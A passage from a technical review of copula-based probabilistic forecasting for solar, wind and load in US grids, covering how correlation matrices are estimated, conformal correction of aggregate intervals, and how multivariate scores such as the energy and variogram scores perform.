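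The effective number is far below 751 because the sites differ greatly in size. *Solar, Wind, and Load Forecasting Dataset for MISO, NYISO, and SPP* (Bryce, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains how the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) made the forecasts. Only 376 of the sites existed, with a combined capacity of 1,396 megawatts. The other 375 were planned projects totaling 56,063 megawatts. If forecast uncertainty is proportional to capacity and all sites within each group are the same size, there are 394 effective sites. Differences in size among the planned projects could easily account for the rest of the gap.

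With so many sites, even a tiny correlation matters. If n sites have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For 284 sites, a correlation of 0.01 almost doubles the standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.25 multiplies it by about 8.5. At 0.25, adding more sites would hardly smooth the total further, because its standard deviation cannot fall below √ρ, or half, of what it would be if the sites were perfectly correlated.

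The correlation of 0.25 describes the scenarios, and the real correlation may differ. NREL simulated the "actual" output of every site, built or planned, from a database of solar radiation. It placed planned projects without exact coordinates at the centre of their county, so some neighbouring sites may be more alike in the data than in reality.

### Adding quantiles as a bound

The standard deviation of a total is never greater than the sum of the sites' standard deviations. For jointly normal forecasts, adding the sites' quantiles therefore gives the widest possible interval, which an operator could use as a cautious bound. This bound was cautious here, but it does not hold for every kind of forecast.

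For example, suppose two plants each produce 100 megawatts, except for a 4% chance of a complete outage. Because 4% is below 5%, the 5% quantile of each plant's output is 100 megawatts, and adding the quantiles gives 200. But if the outages are independent, the chance of at least one is 7.8%, which is above 5%, so the 5% quantile of the total is only 100 megawatts.

Imamura and Kato (2025), in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, proved that the quantile of a total stays at or below the sum of the individual quantiles at every level only if the quantities move in lockstep. *Value at risk* is the financial term for a quantile of losses. For symmetric normal forecasts, the total's quantile exceeds the sum only below the median, which is harmless because it narrows the interval for the total. Exceeding the sum is dangerous when outcomes are discrete or heavy-tailed. *Value-at-Risk,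 Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform of the sum* (2025) also warns that lockstep does not always give the worst case.

### Errors early and late in the day

If the marginal forecasts and R had been right, the copula's 90% intervals would have covered 90% of outcomes. The intervals that assume independence would have covered about 15%, and those made by adding the sites' quantiles 99.9%. All three methods covered less than this, which suggests a fault in the site forecasts they share.

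When Moradi and colleagues sorted coverage by hour, they found that the site forecasts had about the right coverage from 10 am to 1 pm but too little early and late in the day. The copula's coverage of the total was close to zero at 3 pm, which could account for most of its overall shortfall. If each test day had nine hours, with perfect calibration in eight and no coverage in the ninth, coverage at the four levels would be 80%, 71%, 62% and 53%. The copula's figures were between one and three points lower.

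Coverage near zero is hard to explain by intervals that are merely too narrow. It points to a bias that many sites share. Such a bias does more damage to the total than to any one site, because random errors partly cancel in a sum and a shared bias does not. With 284 effective sites and a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the total is about half the sum of the sites' standard deviations, so a shared bias counts for twice as much in the total:

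| Bias at every site, in site standard deviations | Coverage of each site's 90% interval | Coverage of the total's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 74% |
| 1 | 74% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 9% |

Average coverage can hide faults of this kind. Suppose a site's 90% intervals are too wide in six midday hours, where they cover 97% of outcomes, and too narrow in three hours near sunrise and sunset, where they cover 76%. Their average coverage is still 90%. The 50% intervals also look acceptable, with average coverage of about 54%. Gneiting and Resin showed with their "unfocused" forecaster that errors can cancel in pooled PIT values, and here they cancel across the hours of the day. Forecasters can find the problem by checking calibration separately for each hour.

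Bryce and colleagues judged the day-ahead solar forecasts reliable, citing error measures for a few selected sites in each region. Those measures pool all hours, so they could not reveal a fault that occurs only in late afternoon.

A correct correlation matrix R cannot fix marginals that are too narrow. The last step of sampling takes every value from a site's marginal forecast, so each site's scenarios have the same spread as that forecast, whatever the correlations. If every site's forecast has three quarters of the proper standard deviation, the forecast of the total does too, and its 90% intervals cover only 78% of outcomes. The copula's intervals also covered 78%, but the hourly pattern shows that the actual error was less uniform than in this example.

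Neither this study nor its 2026 sequel tests the explanation directly, which would mean recalibrating the site forecasts and aggregating them again. The correlations could also be wrong in the late afternoon, for instance if a bank of cloud affects more sites at once when the sun is low. But a forecast with the right marginals and too little correlation would be unlikely to miss almost every outcome at 3 pm.

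### How faulty marginals change R

The effect of miscalibration on R is easiest to see with normal forecasts, whose normal scores are forecast errors measured in standard deviations. Let vᵢ be the score that a correct marginal forecast would give at site i, and let ρ be the correlation between vᵢ and vⱼ. A miscalibrated forecast gives a different score, wᵢ.

A constant bias or scale error turns the score into wᵢ = aᵢ + cᵢvᵢ, with cᵢ positive. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the correlation between scores is still ρ. R is therefore right, but the sampled values still contain the forecast's error. If a forecast is always 10 megawatts too high, the scenarios for that site are also 10 megawatts too high on average.

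Errors that vary from one occasion to the next do change R. Suppose all sites share an error e with variance τ², independent of the correct scores, so that wᵢ = vᵢ + e. The covariance between two sites rises from ρ to ρ + τ², and the variance at each site rises from 1 to 1 + τ². The correlation becomes

(ρ + τ²) / (1 + τ²).

If each site has its own independent error instead, the variance rises but the covariance does not, and the correlation becomes

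ρ / (1 + τ²).

With ρ = 0.2 and τ² = 0.25, a shared error raises the estimate to 0.36 and independent errors lower it to 0.16. Real forecast errors usually lie between these cases. If the errors at two sites have correlation κ, the estimate is (ρ + κτ²)/(1 + τ²), which exceeds ρ only if κ exceeds ρ. Site forecasts based on the same weather model are likely to have a high κ. *Maximum pseudo-likelihood estimation in copula models for small weakly dependent samples* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which wrong marginals led to overestimated dependence, but the formula shows that wrong marginals can also lower the estimate.

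The higher estimate is useful as long as the forecaster keeps making the same errors. The sites depart from these forecasts with a correlation of 0.36, and a planner who uses the forecasts faces that correlation. If the forecaster has also widened the marginals to allow for the error, the joint forecast is correct. The higher correlation still improves the intervals for the total if the marginals are too narrow, but it doesn't improve those for individual sites. For 284 effective sites, 90% intervals for the total would cover 86% of outcomes with a correlation of 0.36, and only 73% with 0.2.

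Suppose the forecaster retrains the model and removes the error. The right correlation falls to 0.2, but an R estimated from the old forecasts still gives 0.36. Intervals for the total are then 34% too wide, and the 90% intervals cover 97% of outcomes. If the old errors were independent, the estimate of 0.16 is too low after retraining, and the intervals are 10% too narrow. An operator who buys forecasts from a vendor may not know that the vendor has retrained the model. It is therefore safer to rerun the new model on past dates, without giving it the outcomes, and estimate R again from those forecasts.

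Errors can also vary with the hour of the day. Moradi and colleagues estimate one R from all hours together, so a bias that appears only near sunset acts as a varying error. If the sites share a bias of 1.5 standard deviations in one hour out of nine and none in the others, the variance of this error is 0.22, which raises a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.35. The scenarios then use 0.35 in all nine hours, so the intervals for the total are about 31% too wide in the eight hours without the bias. Estimating a separate R for each hour would avoid this, but each estimate would use far fewer observations and be noisier.

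### A formula that absorbs constant bias

The claim that constant bias leaves R unchanged depends on subtracting the mean. The 2025 paper describes its estimate as a Pearson correlation matrix, but prints the formula

R = ZZᵀ / T,

where Z contains the normal scores for every site and T is the number of past hours. This multiplies the scores together without centring them. If every site has a constant bias of 0.5 standard deviations and a true correlation of 0.2, the entries off the diagonal are 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and those on the diagonal are 1.25. Rescaling the diagonal to 1 gives a correlation of 0.36, exactly as if the sites shared a varying error with variance 0.25.

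Without the rescaling, about 7% of scenarios fall below each site's 5% quantile, although the extra spread might partly offset marginals that are too narrow.

The data give some reason to worry about constant bias. Bryce and colleagues report that the day-ahead median forecast was too high on average at all eight MISO solar sites they list, by between 0.04 and 0.22 megawatts. Centring the scores keeps such a bias out of R, but the forecaster must still remove it from the marginals.

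### Testing the copula separately from the marginals

Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that no score for the copula alone is guaranteed to favour the true copula when the marginals can vary, so in general the copula can't be tested without first fixing the marginals. Their proof mixes a distribution with a shifted copy of itself. For example, suppose the outputs of two sites are independent on cloudy days and independent on sunny days, but higher at both sites on sunny days. The copula is the same on both kinds of day, yet over all days the outputs are correlated. If the marginal forecasts miss the difference between cloudy and sunny days, that difference appears as dependence in the copula.

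Fissler and Hoga also point out that PIT values follow the copula of the outcomes if and only if the marginals are correct. They recommend comparing the marginals of two joint forecasts first, and the copulas only if the marginals are about equally accurate. When they applied this two-step test to stock indices, two leading models had equally accurate marginals, but one had the better copula. In their simulations, the test distinguished good copulas from bad ones less reliably when the marginals were badly wrong.

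Other diagnostics have the same limitation. *Copula Calibration* (2013) proposes a version of the PIT histogram for joint forecasts, which becomes uneven when either the marginals or the copula are wrong, so a forecaster also needs the ordinary histograms to tell which is wrong. Confidence intervals for the dependence parameter can also be unreliable. In simulations reported in *Bayesian Computation of Copula-based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection* (2026), they covered the true value much less often when the copula family was wrong, while intervals for the marginal parameters remained accurate. The paper cites a theoretical result that reliable inference about dependence requires both the marginals and the copula to be correct.

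Ranking the PIT values solves part of the problem. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, note that when a forecast is too wide, its PIT values cluster around 0.5, and a wrong forecast can then get a better copula score than the true one. They replace each site's PIT values with evenly spaced values in the same order, which makes them uniform. This removes any fixed distortion that preserves the order, such as a constant bias or scale error. It cannot remove errors that differ between noon and 3 pm, because those change the order. It also leaves the marginal forecasts unchanged, so the sampled values are no better.

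### Correcting the interval for the total

In a follow-up study, *Copula-Based Aggregation and Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for Reliable Renewable Energy Forecasting*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2026) left the site forecasts unchanged and corrected the interval for the total. They call the combined method CoCopula. They tested it on 1,149 solar sites in three grids: the same 751 in MISO, 226 in the Texas grid (ERCOT) and 172 in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains. They used the first six months of data for the initial fit, then updated the correlations monthly and the correction daily.

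The correction uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust intervals according to how far earlier intervals missed. For a 90% interval, it works as follows.

1. For each past hour, measure how far the total fell outside the copula's interval. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
2. Give each past hour a weight that depends on how similar its conditions were to those of the hour being forecast. The conditions include recent output, the hour, the season and the position of the hour within the solar day.
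3. Find the weighted 90% quantile of the recorded distances, and move both ends of the new interval outwards by that amount. If the quantile is negative, the ends move inwards.

For example, if the quantile for late-afternoon hours is 800 megawatts, an interval of 5,000–9,000 megawatts widens to 4,200–9,800. If the quantile for midday hours is −500, the same interval shrinks to 5,500–8,500.

With equal weights, the method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the past and future hours are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Solar forecast errors depend on the season and the time of day, so this assumption is doubtful. The weighted version relies on a weaker form of the assumption. Neither version guarantees 90% coverage at each hour separately.

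The study also used the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. For 90% intervals, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better. Widths and scores are fractions of capacity.

| Method, 90% intervals | MISO coverage | MISO Winkler | ERCOT coverage | ERCOT Winkler | SPP coverage | SPP Winkler |
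|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula alone | 65.5% | 0.168 | 60.9% | 0.473 | 59.6% | 0.252 |
| Copula, equal-weight correction | 88.5% | 0.146 | 90.4% | 0.301 | 88.4% | 0.181 |
| CoCopula | 93.4% | 0.107 | 92.9% | 0.241 | 91.7% | 0.116 |
| NREL's own forecast of the total | 80.9% | 0.140 | 75.0% | 0.349 | 80.9% | 0.176 |
| NREL's forecast, weighted correction | 93.3% | 0.110 | 90.6% | 0.283 | 93.9% | 0.126 |

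The copula alone did worse in MISO than in the 2025 study, but the MISO test period was longer and the initial fit used less data. NREL's direct forecast of the total uses no copula, and its intervals also contained the actual total too rarely, so part of the problem probably lies in the underlying forecasts. The copula's coverage was even lower, so errors in R or in the step from sites to total may also have contributed.

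In MISO, CoCopula's intervals had the same average width as the copula's, about 0.095, but coverage was 28 points higher. The correction narrowed the midday intervals and widened those near sunrise and sunset. We would expect this if the midday intervals had been too wide, perhaps because late-afternoon errors had inflated R. In ERCOT, the intervals had to become much wider, from 0.130 to 0.210. The copula's misses were also larger there, averaging about 4% of capacity, compared with 1% in MISO.

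CoCopula had the best Winkler score in all three grids at the 90% level. In MISO, its lead over NREL's corrected forecast was small, and NREL's forecast was slightly better at the 60% and 70% levels. So an operator who has only site forecasts can get an interval for the total that is about as good as one from a direct forecast.

### Why the site scenarios stay wrong

An operator who only needs to set a reserve for the whole grid can use the corrected interval alone. Checking the power lines between sites also requires scenarios, which the conformal step does not change because it only moves the two ends of the interval for total output. If the corrected interval is wider than the spread of the scenario totals, it does not show which sites should produce more or less in the scenarios.

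Very different corrections can give the same interval for the total. Suppose there are 284 effective sites with a correlation of 0.25, and the standard deviation of the total has to rise by a third. Making every site's forecast a third wider would achieve this, and so would raising the correlation to about 0.45 without changing the site forecasts. The difference in output between two equal sites, which affects the flow on a line between them, has a standard deviation of 1.63 times the original site standard deviation with the wider forecasts and 1.05 times with the higher correlation.

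Scenarios for sites and totals should also be coherent, which *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) defines as satisfying the same constraints as the observations. Here, the site values in each scenario must add up to the total for that scenario. Multiplying all the site values in a scenario by the same factor would make them add up to a corrected total, but it would spread the correction over all the sites in proportion to their output, including sites whose forecasts were already right, and could push some sites above their capacity.

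The alternative is to recalibrate the marginals before sampling. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) does this by multiplying the forecast density by the density of past PIT values. If outcomes have landed in the lowest tenth of their forecasts twice as often as they should, the method doubles the probability there. For solar sites, the PIT values would have to come from the same time of day, because pooling them with midday values would again hide the errors near sunset. The method cannot add probability where the original forecast had none, so a site whose output regularly falls outside its forecast's range needs a new forecast or an explicit bias correction. After recalibrating, the forecaster has to estimate R again from the new PIT values.

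## Hundreds of wind and solar farms forecast together

A grid operator planning two days ahead needs scenarios that cover all sites and hours jointly. Zhang and colleagues built such scenarios for the MISO grid (preprint 2024, published in *Applied Energy* in 2025). Each scenario has hourly values over 48 hours for electricity demand (load) in 6 zones and for the output of 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms. The solar farms are the existing ones in the NREL dataset, without the planned projects that made up most of the 751-site study. Bryce and colleagues took the load from MISO's records and simulated the wind and solar output from weather data.

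Zhang and colleagues compared several models for the marginal forecasts. DeepAR, a recurrent neural network, predicts a beta distribution for each quantity. Two linear models (DLinear and NLinear) and a larger neural network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), predict five quantiles for each quantity, from 10% to 90%, and a smooth curve is fitted to these to get a full distribution. Adding weather forecasts improved all of the models. For example, TFT's average error at a single wind farm fell from 27.0% to 16.1% of capacity.

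They retrained the models every month on all data since January 2018 and tested them in the second week of each month from January to September 2019. For each test forecast, they drew 200 scenarios with a Gaussian copula and 200 by independent sampling.

### The size of the matrix

The copula needs a correlation for every pair of site-hours.

| Target | Series | Quantities over 48 hours | Distinct correlations |
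|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 6 | 288 | 41,328 |
| Wind | 286 | 13,728 | 94 million |
| Solar | 376 | 18,048 | 163 million |

The paper gives the solar dimension as 10,848, and Zhang repeats the figure in the 2025 dissertation *Advancing Time Series Forecasting*, but 376 × 48 is 18,048. The Texas grid in the 2026 study by Moradi and colleagues had 226 solar sites, and 226 × 48 is 10,848, so the printed figure may be left over from work on that grid.

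Load, wind and solar each have their own matrix, so the scenarios don't link a demand error to a wind error at the same hour. An operator who cares about demand minus renewable output would need that link. A single matrix for all 668 series would cover 32,064 quantities.

The matrix R is also indexed by lead time rather than hour of the day. The models issue a forecast every hour, so the twelfth hour ahead is noon in some forecasts and midnight in others, and R averages over both. For solar output, this mixes daylight hours with dark ones. Using only forecasts issued at midnight would separate them, but would leave only one forecast per day for estimating R.

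### Too few separate windows

Zhang and colleagues estimate R from every 48-hour window in the training data, with a new window starting each hour. A year has about 8,700 such windows, but each shares 47 of its 48 hours with the next. Only about 180 windows fit into a year without overlapping.

With 180 independent windows, the standard error of an estimated correlation, (1 − ρ²)/√n, is 0.075 when the true correlation is zero and 0.048 when it is 0.6. Even if every true correlation in the solar matrix were zero, more than a million of the estimates would fall outside ±0.2.

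The overlapping windows add some information, but less than their number suggests, as with the hourly forecasts at the Danish wind farm. If the normal scores at a given lead time have a correlation of 0.9 from one forecast to the next, 8,700 overlapping windows give about as much information as 910 independent ones for estimating a correlation near zero. That number falls to about 450 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 180 at 0.98. In each case, the year of data includes only one winter.

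The estimated matrix is also singular, because even the September model, with 20 months of data, had at most 14,545 windows for 18,048 solar quantities. Sampling from this matrix amounts to multiplying each past window's normal scores by a random number, adding the results and rescaling. The scenarios can therefore only contain error patterns that are combinations of past ones.

The individual errors in R are large, but they mostly cancel in a sum, so they do less harm if the planner only needs a total. For jointly normal forecasts, the estimated variance of a fixed sum has a relative standard error of √(2/n), however many quantities are in the sum. With n = 180 windows, that is about 10% for the variance and 5% for the standard deviation.

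They don't cancel when someone uses R to choose the combination, for example by running an optimiser to find a portfolio of sites and hours with little combined risk. With 180 windows, R has no variance in 17,869 of its 18,048 dimensions, so the optimiser will find portfolios that wrongly appear riskless.

### Estimating fewer numbers

The simplest remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. With the identity matrix I as the target,

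R* = (1 − α)R + αI.

Any α above zero makes the matrix invertible, but the α that minimises the average squared error is s²/(s² + m²), where s² is the variance of the noise in each entry and m² is the mean square of the true correlations. With 180 windows and m = 0.1, α is 0.36. Treating 8,700 overlapping windows as independent would give an α of 0.01, which would leave nearly all the noise in place.

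Shrinking towards the identity assumes that a correlation is more likely to be noise than signal, which is a poor assumption for totals. An α of 0.36 turns a correlation of 0.25 into 0.16. For 376 equal sites at one hour, that makes the standard deviation of the total 20% too small, a larger error than the noise in the original matrix was likely to cause. A better target would be a matrix whose correlations fall with distance and time lag, such as one built from the exponential formula used for single wind farms.

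A factor model assumes that a few shared influences, such as the position of a weather front, explain all the dependence. Each normal score is a weighted sum of k factors plus an independent remainder, so

R = LLᵀ + D,

where L holds the weights and D is diagonal. Ten factors need 180,480 weights for the solar matrix instead of 163 million correlations. Zhang and colleagues mention DeepVAR, a neural network that uses a low-rank structure of this kind. The weakness is local dependence. With one factor and a weight of 0.5 everywhere, two solar farms in the same valley have a correlation of 0.25, and so do two farms a thousand kilometres apart.

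Sparse precision matrices, which Tastu and colleagues used for Danish wind, work better when dependence is local, as when a cloud bank moves from site to site. They treat two distant sites as independent once their neighbours' values are known. This assumption fits badly when one weather model supplies every forecast and has a bias that varies from day to day, because the neighbours' values don't fully reveal the shared error and distant sites remain dependent.

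A separable model multiplies a spatial correlation by a temporal one. If two sites have a spatial correlation of 0.5 and two hours have a temporal correlation of 0.8, the correlation between one site at the first hour and the other at the second is 0.4. The solar matrix then needs 70,500 spatial and 1,128 temporal correlations. But the correlation is still 0.4 if the two sites swap hours, so the model cannot represent weather that reliably reaches the western site first.

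All four remedies still produce a single R for all conditions. Wang, Shen and Liu (2017), in *A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors*, let the dependence change with the forecast. They fitted a mixture of multivariate normal distributions to forecasts and actual outputs together, using hourly data for 2004, and generated scenarios for 2005. Each component of the mixture has its own correlations, and components that make today's forecasts more likely get more weight. The total output of several farms also follows a mixture of normals, so its distribution can be calculated without sampling. The method works for a handful of farms, but for 376 sites over 48 hours, each component would have a covariance matrix with 651 million distinct entries.

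### Normal scores from the training data

Zhang and colleagues compute the normal scores for R from the same data they used to train the marginal models. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new data. Its PIT values are also closer to uniform on the training data than on new data. If a model is trained to predict quantiles, about 10% of the training outcomes will fall below its 10% quantile, even if 20% of new outcomes do.

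The linear models predict each future value from past values at all sites. For solar, even 24 hours of history supplies 9,024 past values, more than the number of windows in the first year, so without some restraint the model could fit its training data exactly. Zhang and colleagues stop training when results on separate validation data no longer improve, which reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it.

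The effect on R depends on which errors the model memorises. Suppose that on new data 30% of the error variance is shared by all sites and 70% is local, so the correct correlation is 0.3. If the model has memorised half of the shared variance, perhaps by learning the dates on which storms arrived late, the correlation estimated from the training errors is 0.18. For 376 equal sites, the standard deviation of the total is then 23% too small, even if the marginals are correct. If the model has instead memorised half of the local variance, the estimated correlation is too high, at 0.46.

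R can also stay accurate when the model overfits. In ordinary least-squares regression with the same predictors for every quantity, overfitting shrinks all the errors in the same proportion, so the marginal forecasts become too narrow but the correlations stay right on average. This is not guaranteed for neural networks.

Forecasts of data that the model has not seen avoid the problem, and monthly retraining makes them easy to produce because each model can forecast the month after its training data end. By September 2019 those forecasts would have covered 243 days, or about 120 separate windows. The standard error of a correlation near zero would be 0.091, compared with 0.057 for the full 20 months of training data, but the estimate would describe the errors that the scenarios have to reproduce.

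With five quantiles, R also depends strongly on the shape of the smooth curve. A fifth of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile, where the normal scores depend on the curve rather than on a fitted quantile. Those outcomes account for about 65% of the variance of a standard normal variable.

### The energy and variogram scores

Let y be the vector of outcomes and x₁, …, x_S the scenarios. The energy score is

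ES = (1/S) Σₛ ‖xₛ − y‖ − (1/2S²) Σₛ Σᵣ ‖xₛ − xᵣ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The first term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster gains nothing on average by issuing scenarios that are too close together. For a single quantity the formula reduces to the continuous ranked probability score. Zhang and colleagues report the energy distance, which is twice the energy score here, so percentage changes are the same.

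The double sum includes each scenario's zero distance from itself, which raises a good forecast's score by about 0.5% with 200 scenarios. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives a version that averages over distinct pairs only, and a faster one that compares each scenario with just one other, so that 200 scenarios require 100 distances instead of 19,900.

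Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed the variogram score, which compares differences between quantities:

VS = Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − (1/S) Σₛ |xₛᵢ − xₛⱼ|ᵖ )².

The power p is usually 0.5 or 1. The weights wᵢⱼ let the forecaster emphasise some pairs. For example, *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) weights each pair of weather stations by the inverse of their distance. Many authors count each pair twice, which doubles every score.

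The variogram score can distinguish two forecasts that the energy score rates equally. In a small example, two farms each produce 50 megawatts. One forecaster issues the scenarios (53, 54) and (47, 46), in which the farms move together. Another issues (53, 46) and (47, 54), in which they move in opposite directions. Every scenario is 5 megawatts from the outcome and each forecaster's two scenarios are 10 megawatts apart, so both energy scores are 2.5. The variogram score with p = 0.5 is 1 for the first forecaster and 7 for the second, because the farms' actual outputs are equal, while their forecast outputs differ by 1 megawatt in each of the first forecaster's scenarios and by 7 in each of the second's.

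The energy score does depend on correlation, though. If the outcome had been (53, 54), the score would have been 2.5 for the first forecaster and 4.5 for the second.

A full variogram score for 18,048 quantities and 200 scenarios requires 33 billion differences per forecast, so Zhang and colleagues calculated two reduced versions, both with p = 0.5. One adds up all sites and compares the totals at different hours, and the other adds up the 48 hours and compares the totals at different sites.

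Their paper and Zhang's dissertation both print the variogram formula without the square, which would let positive and negative errors cancel. The calculation almost certainly included the square, because the reported wind scores are above a million. Without it, each of the 2,304 pairs of hours could add at most 146, the square root of the total wind capacity of 21,400 megawatts, so the score could not exceed about 340,000.

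### What the copula improved

The table shows how much each score changed when the copula replaced independent sampling, calculated from the scores Zhang and colleagues report. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Target and model | Energy, all sites and hours | Energy, system total | Variogram, total across hours | Variogram, 48-hour sums across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, DeepAR | −0.3% | −6.8% | −3.9% | −4.8% |
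| Load, DLinear | −0.3% | −6.5% | −2.5% | −3.8% |
| Load, NLinear | −0.1% | −8.4% | −3.2% | −4.3% |
| Load, TFT | −0.2% | −2.1% | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| Wind, DeepAR | −0.5% | −3.0% | −2.2% | −1.4% |
| Wind, DLinear | +0.1% | −18.4% | −13.3% | −3.2% |
| Wind, NLinear | +0.1% | −18.9% | −13.8% | −3.1% |
| Wind, TFT | +0.1% | −4.8% | −3.2% | −2.9% |
| Solar, DeepAR | +0.8% | −8.0% | −1.3% | +0.3% |
| Solar, DLinear | −0.2% | −20.2% | −4.0% | −2.3% |
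| Solar, NLinear | −0.3% | −20.4% | −4.3% | −2.7% |
| Solar, TFT | −0.2% | −6.9% | −1.4% | −2.3% |

The energy score for all sites and hours barely changed, but the energy score for the system total improved by 2% to 20%. The abstract of the journal version by Zhang and colleagues gives 2%–7%, which matches the range for the TFT rows alone.

According to the preprint, the copula reduced variogram scores by 0.4% to 5%. This range excludes both linear wind models, whose scores improved by more than 13% across hours, and the solar DeepAR model, whose score got slightly worse across sites. That DeepAR model also had the largest increase in the full energy score.

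With hundreds of sites, independent sampling gives a total with very little spread, so the total's energy score is close to the average distance between the forecast's centre and the outcome. A correct normal forecast has an energy score of 1/√2 times that distance, so a correct joint forecast would improve the score by up to 29%. The linear wind and solar models achieved about two thirds of that improvement, but DeepAR and TFT improved by only 3% to 8%.

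The difference could be explained by the neural networks memorising more of the shared error in training, which would leave too little correlation in R. Site forecasts that are too narrow, or a bias shared by many sites, would have a similar effect. None of the study's measures tests calibration separately, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right. The smaller gains for load are less surprising, because assuming independence causes much less error in the forecast of a total over six zones.

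In some cases, good marginals still mattered more than the copula. For total load, TFT with independent sampling had an energy score about 60% lower than that of either linear model with the copula.

### Why the full energy score barely moved

The squared distance between two scenarios is a sum of squared differences, one for each site and hour. Its average depends on the marginal variances, not on the correlations. Correlation only changes how much the distance varies between pairs of scenarios, and that variation is small when there are thousands of weakly correlated quantities. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in very high dimensions with a fixed number of samples, the energy distance can detect only differences in means and in total variance.

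If a very large number of normal quantities have equal variances and a common correlation of 0.25, sampling them independently raises the expected energy score by only about 0.5%. Yet for 376 sites with the same variances and correlation, independent sampling makes the standard deviation of the total almost ten times too small. The changes in the first column of the table are therefore about what a good copula would produce, but a poor one could produce them too.

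The energy score responds only weakly to wrong correlations, even with two quantities. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated pairs of normal variables and compared a perfect forecast with one that had the wrong correlation. Ignoring a perfect correlation raised the score by about 7%. When the true correlation was 0.8, ignoring it raised the score by less than 4%, and forecasting 0.4 raised it by less than 2%. Errors in the mean had far larger effects.

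Ziel and Berk disagree that this makes the energy score a poor detector. They judge a score by the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average difference between two forecasts' scores divided by its standard error, so a small difference can be convincing if it is consistent. In a simulation where the true correlation was zero, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more against forecasts with a correlation of 0.4 and above, while the variogram score reached that level only at 0.6 and above. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), however, found that on financial data the energy score generally separated models less well than its rivals, and the variogram score with p = 0.5 picked the wrong model least often. With p = 2, the variogram score sometimes separated models sharply but was often wrong.

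So the percentages in the table don't show how strong the evidence is. The nine test weeks contain about 1,500 hourly forecasts but only 31 separate two-day windows, and a standard error would have to account for the overlap between forecasts. A change of 0.1% is probably not worth interpreting in either direction.

### What the variogram score misses

Adding 100 megawatts to every site in every scenario leaves the differences between sites unchanged, so the variogram score cannot detect this bias. Golestaneh, Gooi and Pinson (2016), in *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power*, describe the score as sensitive to wrong means, but this is true only when the error differs between sites. For example, the score can detect a bias at one farm because it changes that farm's difference from all the others.

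Narrow marginals can also have the same effect on the variogram score as correlation. If two normal quantities have equal means, equal standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². Independent scenarios with a standard deviation 20% too small therefore have the same distribution of differences as scenarios with the right standard deviation and a correlation of 0.36. If the true correlation is 0.36, the right forecast gets the same variogram score as one whose marginals and copula are both wrong. Checking the total would reveal the error, because the total's standard deviation is 31% too small in the wrong forecast.

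Both scores also give more weight to large sites when outputs are in megawatts. The solar farms range from 0.2 to 138 megawatts, so a forecaster who cares about small ones should divide each farm's output by its capacity before scoring.

### Rank histograms, totals and ramps

A score ranks forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them, so forecasters also use histograms such as the PIT histogram. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) proposes a multivariate rank histogram. For each forecast, the method pools the outcome with the scenarios and counts how many vectors in the pool are no higher than each vector in any component. It then ranks the outcome by its count, breaking ties at random. These ranks should be uniformly distributed over many forecasts.

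This works for a few quantities but fails for thousands. With ten independent quantities, the chance that one scenario is below another in all ten is 1 in 1,024. With 18,048, hardly any vector is below another in every quantity, so nearly all the counts tie, and random tie-breaking makes the histogram flat however good or bad the forecast is. Averaging the outcome's ordinary ranks over all quantities avoids the ties. If the scenarios have too little correlation, this average will be unusually high or low too often.

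The 2008 work compares its histogram with one that uses minimum spanning trees, which are the shortest sets of lines that connect groups of points. The forecaster leaves out each vector in turn, measures the tree through the rest, and ranks the length of the tree that omits the outcome against the others. If this tree is too often among the shortest, the outcome tends to lie far from the scenarios. Since the method uses the same distances as the energy score, it will also be poor at detecting weak correlations among thousands of quantities.

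In high dimensions it is more useful to reduce each scenario to a number that matters to the operator and check that number as an ordinary forecast. The total output at one hour tests the correlations between sites. A single farm's change from one hour to the next tests the correlations between hours, and the change in the total tests both. The difference between eastern and western output tests whether the forecast links distant sites too closely. In the total, that error could be offset if the forecast links nearby sites too weakly. Each quantity gets its own PIT histogram and coverage check. Pinson and Girard also recommend checking events, for instance by comparing the share of scenarios in which wind output drops by 3 gigawatts within three hours with how often such drops occur.

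Zhang and colleagues plot one such comparison, for load. The hourly changes in the copula's scenarios resemble the actual ones, while those from independent sampling are far too large. The plot shows a single forecast, and their test weeks provide too little data for a much stricter check. With 31 separate windows and one total from each, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an interval that covers only 80% of outcomes could easily pass.

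## Weather ensembles reordered to restore dependence

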